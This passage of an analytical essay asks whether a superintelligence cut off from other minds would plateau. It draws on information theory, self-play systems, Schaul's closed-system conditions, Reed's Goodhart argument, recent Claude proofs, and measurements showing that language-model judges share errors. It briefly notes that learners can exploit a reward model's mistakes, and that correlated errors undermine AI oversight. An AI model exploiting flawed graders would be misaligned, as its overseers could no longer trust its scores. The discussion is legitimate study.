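3. A mind that loses contact with other minds can't replace what they supplied.
4. So an isolated mind eventually plateaus, however able it was to begin with.

Step 2 is true of most people. A chemist hears about problems from colleagues, reads their results and learns from referees where she went wrong. But step 3 doesn't follow, because she can also discover problems and mistakes through experiments. If she were alone on an island with a well-stocked laboratory, some of her results would still contradict her predictions.

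The chemist on the island has lost contact with other minds but not with the physical world. A superintelligence with its own laboratories and telescopes would be in the same position, while one confined to a computer without instruments would have lost both. If only the confined machine plateaued, the cause would be its lack of contact with the physical world rather than its isolation from other minds, and the result would not support the relational picture of Evans and colleagues.

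Information theory sets an exact limit for the confined machine. Let W stand for the state of the world outside, S₀ for the contents of the machine's memory when it loses contact, and Sₜ for the contents at a later time t. The mutual information I(W; S) is the number of bits that S reveals about W. If nothing from outside reaches the machine after the start, then

I(W; Sₜ) ≤ I(W; S₀)

By the data processing inequality, an isolated machine cannot gain information about the outside world just by processing the data it already has. If someone outside tosses a fair coin after contact ends, the machine has only an even chance of guessing the result, however long it thinks. The same is true of a million machines isolated together.

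The inequality limits information about the world, though, not ability. Most people can't name the two prime factors of 8,051 (83 and 97) without working them out, but the number itself determines them, and no observation would help. In the same way, a confined machine could keep proving theorems, writing better programs and finding patterns in old data that everyone had missed. It couldn't discover facts for which its records contain no evidence.

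### Chollet and Yudkowsky

The AI researcher François Chollet gave a well-known version of the argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has long warned about superintelligence, answered it passage by passage the same year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*.

Chollet held that intelligence is always part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. One of his examples was children who grow up without human contact and never acquire language. Yudkowsky compares this with vision. The visual cortex doesn't develop well in the dark, because our ancestors always grew up in the light and natural selection never favored brains that could develop without it. They also always grew up among other people, so natural selection never favored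 children who could develop alone. Children do depend on other people, then, but this may be due more to human ancestry than to the nature of minds in general.

Chollet also argued that civilisation as a whole would create superhuman AI, and that such an AI could not build an AI more intelligent than itself, just as no individual human can. Yudkowsky replies that this would follow only if no single system could far surpass what civilisation had achieved with great effort, and that chess and Go programs have already done so. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and played far above the human level after three days of playing against itself.

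Yudkowsky also cites the game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online under four chess masters. The game shows that one mind can outplay many, but not that it could have become so good alone, because Kasparov had learned chess from other people. This makes it weaker evidence than AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without using human games.

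Chollet's remaining objection concerns bottlenecks. In an interview clip, AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that systems can improve themselves, but says that they typically don't explode, because improving one part turns another part into the bottleneck. We can put a number on this. Suppose thinking takes up a fraction f of the time that research needs, and experiments and waiting take up the rest. If thinking becomes s times faster, research as a whole becomes

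1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. When f is one half, thinking 1,000 times faster doesn't quite double the pace. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but not to new physics or biology experiments, and guesses that progress might be 50 times faster. By the formula, thinking would have to take up about 98% of the time. That might be true of mathematics, but hardly of medicine, where somebody has to wait and see whether the patients recover.

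A bottleneck of this kind slows research without stopping it. Chollet also claimed that science has advanced at a steady, linear pace, though Yudkowsky disputes that this was true for most of history. Even if Chollet is right, linear progress isn't a plateau in either sense.

### Learning by playing against oneself

AlphaGo Zero's training shows how a program can improve without outside help. Before each move, the program searched possible continuations, guided by a neural network that estimated which moves were promising and who would win. This search usually found a better move than the one the network initially rated highest. After each game, training adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the actual winner, so the next search started from better estimates.

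The program's opponent was always about as strong as the program itself, so the problems got harder as it improved. The rules determined who had won, so every game gave the program indisputable feedback. It needed no information about the world, because good play in Go follows entirely from the rules.

Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, explain in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) why learning so often stops in other settings. They start from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that bring rewards. The program generates its own training data, but in a small world that never changes, it settles into taking the same actions in the same situations. Its data then contain nothing new, and it stops learning.

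Language models can have a related problem when they train on their own writing. Suppose a model uses a phrase in one sentence out of a hundred, then writes 100 sentences and learns only from those. The chance that the phrase appears in none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and once lost, it is unlikely to return. Over many rounds, the model loses one rare thing after another. Continuing to train on the original text as well would greatly reduce this loss.

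Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues propose adding other learners. As cheetahs evolved to run faster, their prey had to as well, which put more pressure on the cheetahs. Two programs that train against each other can likewise keep creating new problems for each other. A beginner can learn from an opponent at its own level, but if it trained only against a grandmaster, it would never win a game and so never get a reward to learn from.

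Yet they concede that such arms races are limited. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the strategies worth playing narrow as players improve, until only a few remain that beat one another in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors. More play then brings little that is new. They also say that even present systems with many learners don't yet achieve what they call compounding innovation, in which each advance opens the way to the next.

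The evidence from Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also doesn't show that other minds are necessary. The learners that stagnated were in small, unchanging worlds, and the researchers describe ways to produce novelty without other learners, such as rewarding a program for reaching unfamiliar situations or letting the environment adapt to it. They object that a designer must still choose which direction to explore. This is a real difficulty, but a group of learners also has to explore in a useful direction, and their own examples of groups that got stuck suggest that groups often don't.

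Their best example of missing data is the double-slit experiment, in which light passing through two narrow slits forms a pattern of bright and dark bands. They argue that a program that had learned everything people knew before the experiment could not have predicted the result. This seems right, but a thousand such programs talking to each other could not have predicted it either. A physicist working alone would still have seen the bands, so the example shows that learners need experiments rather than colleagues.

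Players may also stop improving at a game because they have nearly exhausted it. Two people who never lose at noughts and crosses have nothing left to improve. To show that an isolated superintelligence would plateau for a more interesting reason, we would need a subject in which it couldn't learn more even though much remained to be learned.

### Three conditions for a closed system

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, considers such a machine directly. Tom Schaul, also at Google DeepMind, imagines a closed system that takes in nothing and sends nothing out. Inside it, an agent learns partly from its own output. An observer outside judges whether the agent is getting better but can't pass the judgement in, so the system needs some built-in substitute, such as a score or an artificial critic. Schaul argues that the agent can master any ability if three conditions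 hold:

- **Feedback:** the built-in score tells the agent enough and stays in line with what the observer cares about.
- **Coverage:** the agent keeps producing varied enough experience to include everything the observer cares about.
- **Capacity:** the agent has enough memory and computing power.

Schaul sets capacity aside as a practical matter that may be temporary. Feedback is harder because, as he points out, learning uses feedback to correct behaviour but doesn't correct the feedback itself. A pupil who marks her own exams with a faulty answer key will learn the wrong answers. Coverage is a separate problem, because even a critic that always ranks good ideas above bad ones is no use if the agent never comes up with the good ones.

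Schaul argues that none of the methods for training language models at the time gave good enough feedback for this. Predicting the next word of existing text provides reliable feedback but can't take a model beyond that text. Human ratings reflect what people want, but an isolated system has no people to provide them. A second model trained to imitate the ratings could work in isolation, but the learner may exploit its errors. Schaul therefore suggests that the learner play many "language games", such as debates and negotiations, each with its own rules and score. It is easier to design a reliable score for one narrow game than for everything at once.

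None of the three conditions mentions other minds. Schaul does suspect that a circle of philosophers talking for thousands of years would get further than one long-lived philosopher talking to himself, because interaction produces variety, but he offers this as an intuition. If he is right about the conditions, interaction with other minds matters only to the extent that it helps meet them.

#### Language models without human problems

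Researchers began trying this with language models in 2025. In a system called Absolute Zero, Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one model invent small programming puzzles and then solve them. Ordinary software ran the programs to check the answers. The model received no reward for inventing a puzzle that it always solved or never solved, which kept the puzzles near the limit of its ability. On tests of coding and mathematics, it scored higher overall than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had prepared. However, it still depended on human writing, because it started from a model that had already learned from a huge amount of it.

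In the same year, Chengsong Huang and colleagues removed the outside check as well. In their system, R-Zero, one copy of a model wrote mathematics problems and another answered each several times, with the most common answer counted as correct. Scores on mathematics tests rose even as this feedback became less reliable. As the problems got harder, the share of the most common answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds.

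A simple calculation shows what unreliable feedback costs. Suppose a machine makes N attempts at something, their quality follows a bell curve, and a judge's scores correlate with true quality at ρ (rho). If the machine keeps the attempt with the highest score, and quality and scores together follow the usual two-variable bell curve, its expected gain is

gain = ρ × m

where m is how far the best of N attempts stands above the average, measured in standard deviations. For 100 attempts, m is about 2.5. A perfect judge therefore gives a gain of 2.5, a judge with ρ at 0.7 gives about 1.8, and one with ρ at 0.1 gives only 0.25. Making 10,000 attempts raises that last figure only to 0.39, so a fast machine can't make up for a poor judge just by trying more often. But as long as ρ stays above zero, the machine makes some progress. It stops improving only if the judge's scores lose all connection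 with quality, which could happen once the attempts go beyond anything the judge can assess.

### Practice in the real world

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026), Tom Reed applied a similar argument to AI companies that hope to automate their own research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed thinks a data centre full of brilliant AI researchers, largely separate from the rest of the economy, would keep getting better at its own tests without becoming much better at curing Alzheimer's disease or running a large company.

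Reed's main premise is that nobody gets good at most things without practice. Programming is unusual because the written record contains the work itself, while for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from such a record to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He also doubts that a model able to perfectly predict the text of a president's biography could win an election. Learning more efficiently wouldn't help where the relevant data don't exist.

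The data centre also couldn't tell whether it was improving. Reed reports that software maintainers would reject almost half of the changes that SWE-bench's automatic graders accept. If graders are this unreliable for programs, which a computer can at least run, it is hard to see how the data centre would grade its plans for winning an election. He adds that markets generate some information that no simulation could supply.

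Reed's data centre is isolated from customers, voters and patients, but it contains a great many AI researchers, so it isn't isolated from other minds. If his argument is sound, interaction among those researchers isn't enough to prevent a plateau. The outside signal he wants often has nothing to do with minds. A treatment for Alzheimer's disease works or fails in the patients' brains, whatever anyone thinks of it. An election does depend on what voters think, but the voters are part of the test, as a chess opponent is.

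The premise about practice may also be too strong. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others, so practice in one area may bring some skill in the rest. Reed disagrees. He says companies improve their models one failure at a time, and that he has seen no compelling evidence that the newer training methods generalise much further. Training a model intensively on one ability and measuring which others improve would help settle this.

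Reed considers the reply that an isolated machine might not need to know everything if it could develop a method of learning so fast that it caught up soon after leaving the data centre. He doubts that it could recognise the best learning method without a varied set of real problems to try it on. But it would at least have old problems to use. Researchers could hide everything written after a certain year, let a learning method study the rest, then reveal the later records gradually and see how well it learned from them. This wouldn't test skills that nobody has recorded, but it would be a much better test than one the machine made up.

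### Mathematics without a human critic

Mathematics should be the easiest subject for an isolated machine to keep improving in. Any theorem can lead to further questions, the machine needs no laboratory, and it can check its work with a proof checker such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

In Schaul's example of such a closed system, an agent writes proofs, Lean checks them, and the agent gets a point for each new theorem it proves from a list. It also collects useful intermediate results, which make later proofs easier. The outside observer waits to see whether the agent will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Schaul warned that mathematics isn't typical, because the proof checker removes most of the difficulty with feedback.

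Two years later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude, so it didn't come from a closed system. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the formal version runs to about 17 million lines, and the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. The mathematician James Maynard noted that nobody fully understood it yet. Alex Kontorovich, also a mathematician, said in Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* that he didn't understand it yet either, but that the computer was "way pickier than I am". So a computer checked the proof, as a critic would, before any human could have.

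However, the approach didn't come from the checker. In his announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he had planned to combine two ideas that already worked in a simpler setting, and that he guided Claude to a similar situation for the full problem. Claude then far outpaced him. The argument also derives from an earlier one by the mathematician Stepanov, who had dealt with a related version of the hypothesis.

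#### The invariant subspace problem

Claude had less human help with another problem. Imagine a globe turning on its axis. Every point on the axis stays where it is, and every point in the plane of the equator moves to another point in that plane. The axis and the plane are invariant subspaces, meaning that the rotation never moves anything out of them. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had asked whether every operator of a certain kind on a Hilbert space, a version of ordinary space with infinitely many dimensions, has such a subspace. (The single point at zero and the whole space don't count.)

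On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper, with Claude as its only author, which proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator without one. The Russian journalist Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, and the Vietnamese news site behind CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026) describe how the proof came about:

1. OpenAI published a manuscript on a weaker problem, about hyperinvariant subspaces. (CafeF dates it to 27 September and Antipov to October.)
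2. An unreleased version of Claude read the manuscript on 5 November.
3. Claude took over the general idea of building the operator out of blocks, but found another way for the blocks to interact. It began with spaces of finitely many dimensions, added more and more blocks with tiny disturbances linking them, and defined the operator as the limit of this process.
4. By 14 November, Claude had a proof that any invariant subspace of this operator would lead to a contradiction.
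5. Anthropic's mathematicians read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation, and the company published a version that Lean accepts.

Lean can't verify whether the formal statement expresses the famous problem or an easier one, and CafeF points out that someone still has to check this. Go Check Yourself, a site that audits such claims, did so a few days later. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that three proof checkers accepted the proof and that the statement matches the original problem. As a further test, the auditors removed one condition, which makes the statement false, and Lean rejected the altered version.

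This case counts against the claim that only other minds can supply correction. People read the proof, but the checkers would have caught a false step without them. It is much less clear that Claude could have succeeded in isolation. The problem came from people, and the idea of using blocks came from a manuscript only a few weeks old. A machine that had lost contact with the world on 1 September 2026 would never have seen that manuscript. It might have thought of using blocks itself, since everything it needed followed from mathematics that was already known, but nobody has tested this.

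Other AI results also rest on earlier work. Anthropic says that Claude used "important prior work" to reach a new lower bound related to the Riemann zeta function. In November 2026, a committee of outside experts (Douglas, Gross and colleagues) reported on OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. They said the proof lacked proper credit for the human work it relied on.

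The plateau argument has to show that an isolated machine would exhaust the earlier work it took with it and couldn't add to that work. Showing that the machine depends on earlier work isn't quite enough, because that work would include ideas nobody had yet combined. In mathematics, Claude has already added to earlier work, since the blocks in its work interact in a way that was new and that other mathematicians can now use.

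A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true but, unlike a colleague, can't judge whether it matters. A machine that earned a point for every new theorem could go on forever proving trivial ones about larger and larger numbers. It would need some other measure of progress, such as how much a new result shortens the proofs of old ones. That measure would work in isolation, though it might slowly drift away from what human mathematicians find important.

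### Where the plateau would lie

*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, an online essay from 2023, gives a more numerical version of the argument ("foom" is slang for an intelligence explosion). A language model trained on human writing learns to imitate people, not superhuman minds. The essay argues that to go much further, the model would need at least as much additional writing by minds more able than people, which would have to come from the best existing models.

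Suppose each generation of models is k times as able as the last. It needs k times as much text, and each piece of text costs k times as much to produce, so the total cost rises by k². If computing power also grows k-fold, each generation takes k times as long as the one before. Suppose k is 2 and the first step takes a year:

| Ability, compared with the start | Years needed if computing power doubles each time | Years needed if computing power stays fixed |
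|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | 7 | 21 |
| 16 | 15 | 85 |

In the middle column, ability is the number of years plus one, so it rises in a straight line with no plateau. In the right-hand column, which fits an isolated machine that can't build more hardware, ability is √(3t + 1) after t years. Growth keeps slowing, which is a plateau in the weaker sense, but ability has no ceiling. The assumptions were meant to show that progress would be slow, but even under them it never stops. The essay measures ability by IQ, which means little so far above the human range, as its author partly concedes. A note added later at the end of the essay exempts mathematics and perhaps programming, where automatic checks could let models train themselves to a far superhuman level.

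An isolated superintelligence must have a ceiling, because a machine of finite size has limited memory and speed, but that ceiling needn't be low. MIRI calls the assumption that it must be low the "bounded, therefore harmless" fallacy. A supernova's heat is also finite, but a fireproof suit wouldn't save anyone standing next to it. There is no reference to the human level in the four steps of the plateau argument, and an isolated superintelligence is already far above that level, so a plateau wouldn't bring it back down to ours.

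The plateau would probably also be uneven. After Alpöge's announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That describes mathematics and much of programming, where a confined machine least needs anything from outside. In medicine or politics, it would have only the evidence it had when it lost contact. It might then do mathematics beyond anything people could follow, but know no more about medicine than a very well-read doctor from the year it was sealed.

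Meanwhile, people outside would keep running experiments. With enough time, their medicine would surpass the machine's, though their mathematics might not. A machine with its own laboratory could keep up much better, even if it never spoke to anyone.

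## Whether simulating many minds removes the dependence on others

A machine that never spoke to anyone could still simulate other minds to interact with. Foresight Institute's *More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* proposes putting a thousand emulated brains, computer copies detailed enough to think as the originals do, in a box. The brains could talk to one another, run as fast as the hardware allowed, have children and teach them, and experiment with ways of organising themselves. The philosopher David Chalmers had dismissed brain emulation as a route to superintelligence because a copy of a human brain has only human intelligence. Foresight Institute answers that human societies, such as the scientific community of the past 500 years, show how much more ordinary brains can do together.

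Evans and colleagues could cite the box as an example of their own view. They imagine an agent that sets up an internal society when it faces a hard problem, and members of that society set up smaller ones when they get stuck. They also write that robust reasoning is a social process "even when it occurs within a single mind". A critic can therefore argue that the defender of the lone superintelligence hasn't shown that a lone mind can keep improving, because he has turned that mind into a community.

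Even if the critic is right, the simulated community still exchanges nothing with anyone outside it. The critic's reply supports the claim that intelligence depends on a structure of many minds, but the critic has conceded that outside minds may be unnecessary. To defend the prediction of a plateau, the critic has to name something that real colleagues supply and simulated ones can't.

### Bostrom's three forms

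In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms that a superintelligence could take. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises them:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. By the definition on the EA Forum, its overall performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system".
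- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't. It needn't be faster than people at the things they can already do.

The thousand emulated brains would be a collective superintelligence if they performed well enough, and running them fast would give them a further advantage. At 1,000 times human speed, they would experience a year in just under nine hours. Bostrom's definition doesn't require the smaller intellects to have separate bodies or computers, so a single isolated machine can be a collective. No member has to be cleverer than a person, although Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others. The thousand might, for example, design a better kind of mind.

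The reading group's guide suggests that one fast system should do at least as well as a comparable collective, because a collective has to divide its work and spend time communicating. If a proof has 100 steps and each depends on the one before, a thousand people will finish it hardly any sooner than one person, while someone who thinks a thousand times faster will finish a thousand times sooner. One possible exception the guide considers is that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches. But it adds that a single fast system could also try different approaches at different times, which would give it the structure of many minds spread out over time.

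Simulating more minds may also help less than the comparison with science suggests. In the discussion below the guide, one reader reported that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The reader blamed poor organisation, saying that scientists can't keep up with each other's writing. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. On either explanation, a thousand emulated scientists might achieve far less than a thousand times what one would.

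### When simulated thinkers count as several minds

We can't count minds by counting computers. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that one chip can process several conversations at once, and that several machines may contribute to a single conversation. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) suggests counting computations instead, which avoids having to decide where one system ends and another begins. But the critic has to decide this in order to claim that the box contains a community.

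Four tests seem reasonable. We can ask whether two simulated thinkers have separate information, separate memories, separate goals or separate errors.

Chalmers favours something close to the memory test. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes what we talk to as a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. It isn't the model itself, which doesn't change during a conversation, or the hardware, which may change halfway through. On this view, two conversations with the same model involve two such entities.

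Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, prefer to count by goals. In their example, an assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to improve somebody's internet connection, and one of the AI systems involved breaks the law. For legal purposes, they look for lasting units with distinct, coherent goals, because a penalty deters an agent only if it frustrates that agent's own goals. By this test, the original and its seventeen copies could count as one agent if they share a goal, even if they count as eighteen by the memory test.

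Here is how the tests apply to three things that people might call a community inside one machine or one head:

| | Information | Memories | Goals | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Go program playing itself | Shared | Shared | Opposed | Mostly shared |
| A novelist's characters | Separate only in the story | Separate only in the story | Separate only in the story | Limited by what the novelist knows |
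| Minsky's mental agents | Separate | Partly separate | Separate but very narrow | Separate |

When AlphaGo Zero played against itself, both sides saw the whole board and used the same neural network, so if the network underrated a kind of move, it did so for both sides. Only their goals differed, because each side was trying to beat the other, but that was enough for the program to improve. In a card game, two copies of a program would also have different information, because neither could see the other's hand.

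A novelist can write a detective who doesn't know who the murderer is, even though she knows herself. But if she wrongly believes that arsenic has a strong taste, no chemist in her novel will correct her. She can still use her characters to check her work. When she asks what a suspicious detective would make of the butler's story, she may notice a hole in her plot that she had the knowledge to find but had never looked for.

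Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, argue that the characters a language model plays in conversation have beliefs and intentions, because we can't efficiently predict the conversation without attributing these to them. They presume that characters in books, such as Frodo Baggins, have no minds. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that different computers may produce successive replies, with only a transcript connecting them. He compares this to a patient who sees a new doctor at every appointment. The new doctor doesn't become the old one by reading the notes. Keeling and Street reply that two running copies of the same model are exact functional duplicates, unlike the two doctors.

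They also hold that the user and the model create the character's mind together, as two players do in Dungeons & Dragons. A machine that plays every part has no user, so their argument doesn't show that its characters would have minds, unless one character could act as the user for another.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the mind itself as a society. He called its members agents, but they are much simpler than today's AI agents. *Examining the Society of Mind* compares each to a typical component of a computer program. When a child builds a tower of blocks, for example, one agent finds a block, another grasps it and another lets it go. Foresight Institute likens its box to Minsky's theory, but the box contains a thousand whole people, while Minsky wanted to explain how parts without minds could form a mind.

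Minsky's agents pass most of the tests. The agent that finds blocks has information the grasping agent lacks, and either can fail while the other works. But neither is a mind, and the tests can help us decide whether we have one thing or two, but not whether either thinks. For the critic's purposes, a member of a community should at least be able to consider the question under discussion, form a view and criticise somebody else's.

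### Whether any mind is ever alone

Without some such condition, the critic's reply becomes trivial. Every brain has specialised regions, and even a pocket calculator has separate circuits for adding and displaying the result. If any internal division counts as a community, no mind is alone. The claim that good thinking needs many minds would then be true of everything that thinks, so it couldn't help us predict which machines will keep improving.

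The best answer is to count only parts that can take a position on the question, and then check whether the exchange between them matters. The calculator isn't a community, because its display circuit can't take a position on the sum. To test whether exchange matters in a machine that does have such parts, we could give it the same total computation but stop the parts from reading one another's work. If its results got worse, the exchange was helping. If they stayed the same, calling the machine a community wouldn't help explain how it solves problems.

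This answer makes the critic's claim testable. A program can solve a sudoku without any rival viewpoints, by trying every arrangement of digits until one works, so good problem-solving doesn't always need them. The critic would do better to limit the claim to problems with too many possibilities to try one by one. Even then, a sealed machine could contain the necessary viewpoints, so the claim wouldn't imply that isolation causes a plateau.

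In principle, a single processor with enough memory could run the whole community. It would compute a small step of the first member's thinking, store the result, do the same for every other member, deliver their messages and start again. Each member would think and say exactly what it would on its own computer. Running a thousand members would take about a thousand times as long as running one, plus the time needed to switch between them. Given enough time and memory, one isolated computer could therefore work out anything that a thousand computers could work out by communicating only with one another.

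A single processor may still run many minds, just as a laptop that switches rapidly between a chess game and a spelling checker runs two programs. But spreading a community of minds over many machines makes it faster without giving it a new kind of ability. We might never agree on how many minds a machine contains, but that needn't affect forecasts of what it could discover.

### What a simulated partner can't know

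The data processing inequality applies to simulated colleagues too, so simulating them can't give a sealed machine any new information about the outside world. Suppose Dora and Emil each toss a fair coin in secret and write down 1 for heads or 0 for tails. They want to know the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same.

Dora has a 1. The answer is 0 if Emil also has a 1, and 1 if he has a 0. These are equally likely, so she can only guess and will be right half the time. Emil is in the same position. Each bit by itself carries no information about the answer, but the two together determine it.

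Suppose Dora simulates Emil. However well she captures his character, she has to make up the result of his coin toss, so she is still right half the time. If she simulates a thousand Emils, about 500 will have each result, and the majority's answer will be no better than a guess. But if the real Emil sends her one bit giving the result, she knows the answer.

Simulation would help if Emil chose his bit instead of tossing a coin. If Dora knew that he chose 1 in 80% of cases, she could predict his bit, and therefore the answer, with 80% accuracy without hearing from him. The accuracy of her simulation would depend on how well she knew his habits.

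The missing bit needn't come from a mind, either. Dora could read it in a note that Emil had left in an envelope. Having other real minds around also doesn't guarantee that any of them will share the information. On the social network that Li and colleagues studied, AI agents rarely combined information that different agents held, and most posts received no reply.

Self-driving cars show the same limit in practice. According to Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, Waymo said in 2021 that its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Its cars crashed much less often than the average human driver, but at the time of the article they still had trouble following directions from police officers. To simulate these encounters accurately, Waymo would have had to simulate the officer's brain as well as body.

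A reader named Isaac King argued that the real world, like chess, follows fairly simple rules, those of physics, so a machine could practise in a simulated world as chess programs do by playing themselves. Understanding AI replies that the rules aren't enough without the starting position. A government planning to invade Taiwan would need to know where Taiwan's troops are, how good their morale is and whether its allies have secret weapons, and nobody can deduce these facts from physics.

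Simplifying a simulation can also hide faults. Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so engineers have to decide what to leave out. If they don't realise that fuel sloshing in the tank can push a rocket off course, they may leave it out. Their simulated rockets will then fly straight, and a thousand simulated engineers who study those flights won't find the fault.

#### Preferences that nobody has revealed yet

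Reed makes a stronger claim about markets. He suspects that even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator couldn't produce the data needed to learn some commercial skills, because those data don't exist anywhere until people choose what to buy. He calls this a Hayekian point, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices bring together knowledge scattered among millions of people. (Reed notes that another economist, Ludwig von Mises, had made the point earlier.)

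Reed gives the example of Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy alone, but within about five minutes of play his plans are irrelevant.

Economists were arguing about whether a computer could replace a market long before modern AI. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), the Polish economist Oskar Lange held that a computer could quickly solve the equations that a market solves by slow trial and error. This addresses the worry about calculation, but the computer would still need information about what people want. Even if wants are states of brains, and brains obey physics, as King might say, somebody would still have to examine those brains, and the machine would then no longer be isolated.

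A better reason to doubt Reed is that people's preferences are often predictable. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model answer survey questions in each person's place. The model's answers matched people's answers about 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. So "unsimulable" is too strong for many preferences. But the model relied on the interviews, and the survey questions were mostly about things on which people already had views. It would have less relevant information for predicting responses to an invention nobody had seen, or the choices of customers whose tastes had changed since the interview.

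The emulated people in the box could also trade with one another. Their market would produce real prices, but these would reflect what the emulated people wanted. Reed allows a similar exception for programming, where an AI company benefits from being its own customer. A sealed community could likewise become very good at serving itself but learn little about what people outside would buy.

### How many judges a thousand copies are worth

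Many questions can be answered without new information. For example, a system that simulates many minds already has everything it needs to find a mistake in a proof. Whether the simulated minds find it depends on whether they all tend to miss the same things.

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if judges each have the same chance, above one half, of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right grows toward certainty as judges are added. With judges who are each right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time, a majority of eleven about 75% and a majority of 101 about 98%. But 101 identical judges who always give the same answer are still right only 60% of the time.

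Most groups fall somewhere in between. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two judges, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always err together. If one judge's error has variance v, the average error of n judges has variance

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the errors were independent, m judges would have an average error with variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

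m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0.5, 1,000 copies are worth 1,000/500.5, or about 2 independent judges. If r is 0.1, they are worth about 10. The effective number can never exceed 1/r, however many copies we add. A machine therefore soon gains more independent opinions by making its simulated thinkers differ than by adding copies.

#### Measurements on language models

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this correlation for nine language models from seven developers. The models classified pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The most common answer among 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, hardly better than the best single model. Kohli estimated that independent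 models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applies the same formula to models that judge which of two responses is better. In one panel of leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, each model was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

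| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small models, each with two kinds of instructions (ten judges) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: three leading models from three companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading and five small models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

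Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number of judges measures lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The three leading models had an effective number of only 1.4, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time. The mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, because its independence didn't fully make up for its weaker judges.

Kohli also estimates that panels of ten people are equivalent to between 4 and 5.8 independent judges, about twice the figure for the nine models. This comparison favours people because the most common human answer was correct by definition, so most people could never share the same wrong answer, as all nine models could.

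More capable models seem to make more similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that this relationship is strong and that harder questions don't explain much of it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend, and also found higher correlations between models from the same developer. Kohli found only slightly higher correlations between models from the same developer, and the three most closely correlated pairs in that panel came from different companies. If the trend continues, a very capable machine may find it hard to simulate minds that are as capable as itself but make different mistakes.

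#### Copies of one model

A machine that simulates a community by itself is more like several copies of one model than a panel of models from different companies. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, had models answer each question eight times and measured how often two wrong answers matched. Two of the models could answer directly or after writing out their reasoning. On difficult science questions with four options, two wrong answers from the smaller of these models matched 65% of the time without reasoning and 77% with it. If the errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, about 33% would have matched. Reasoning increased the matches in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five tests.

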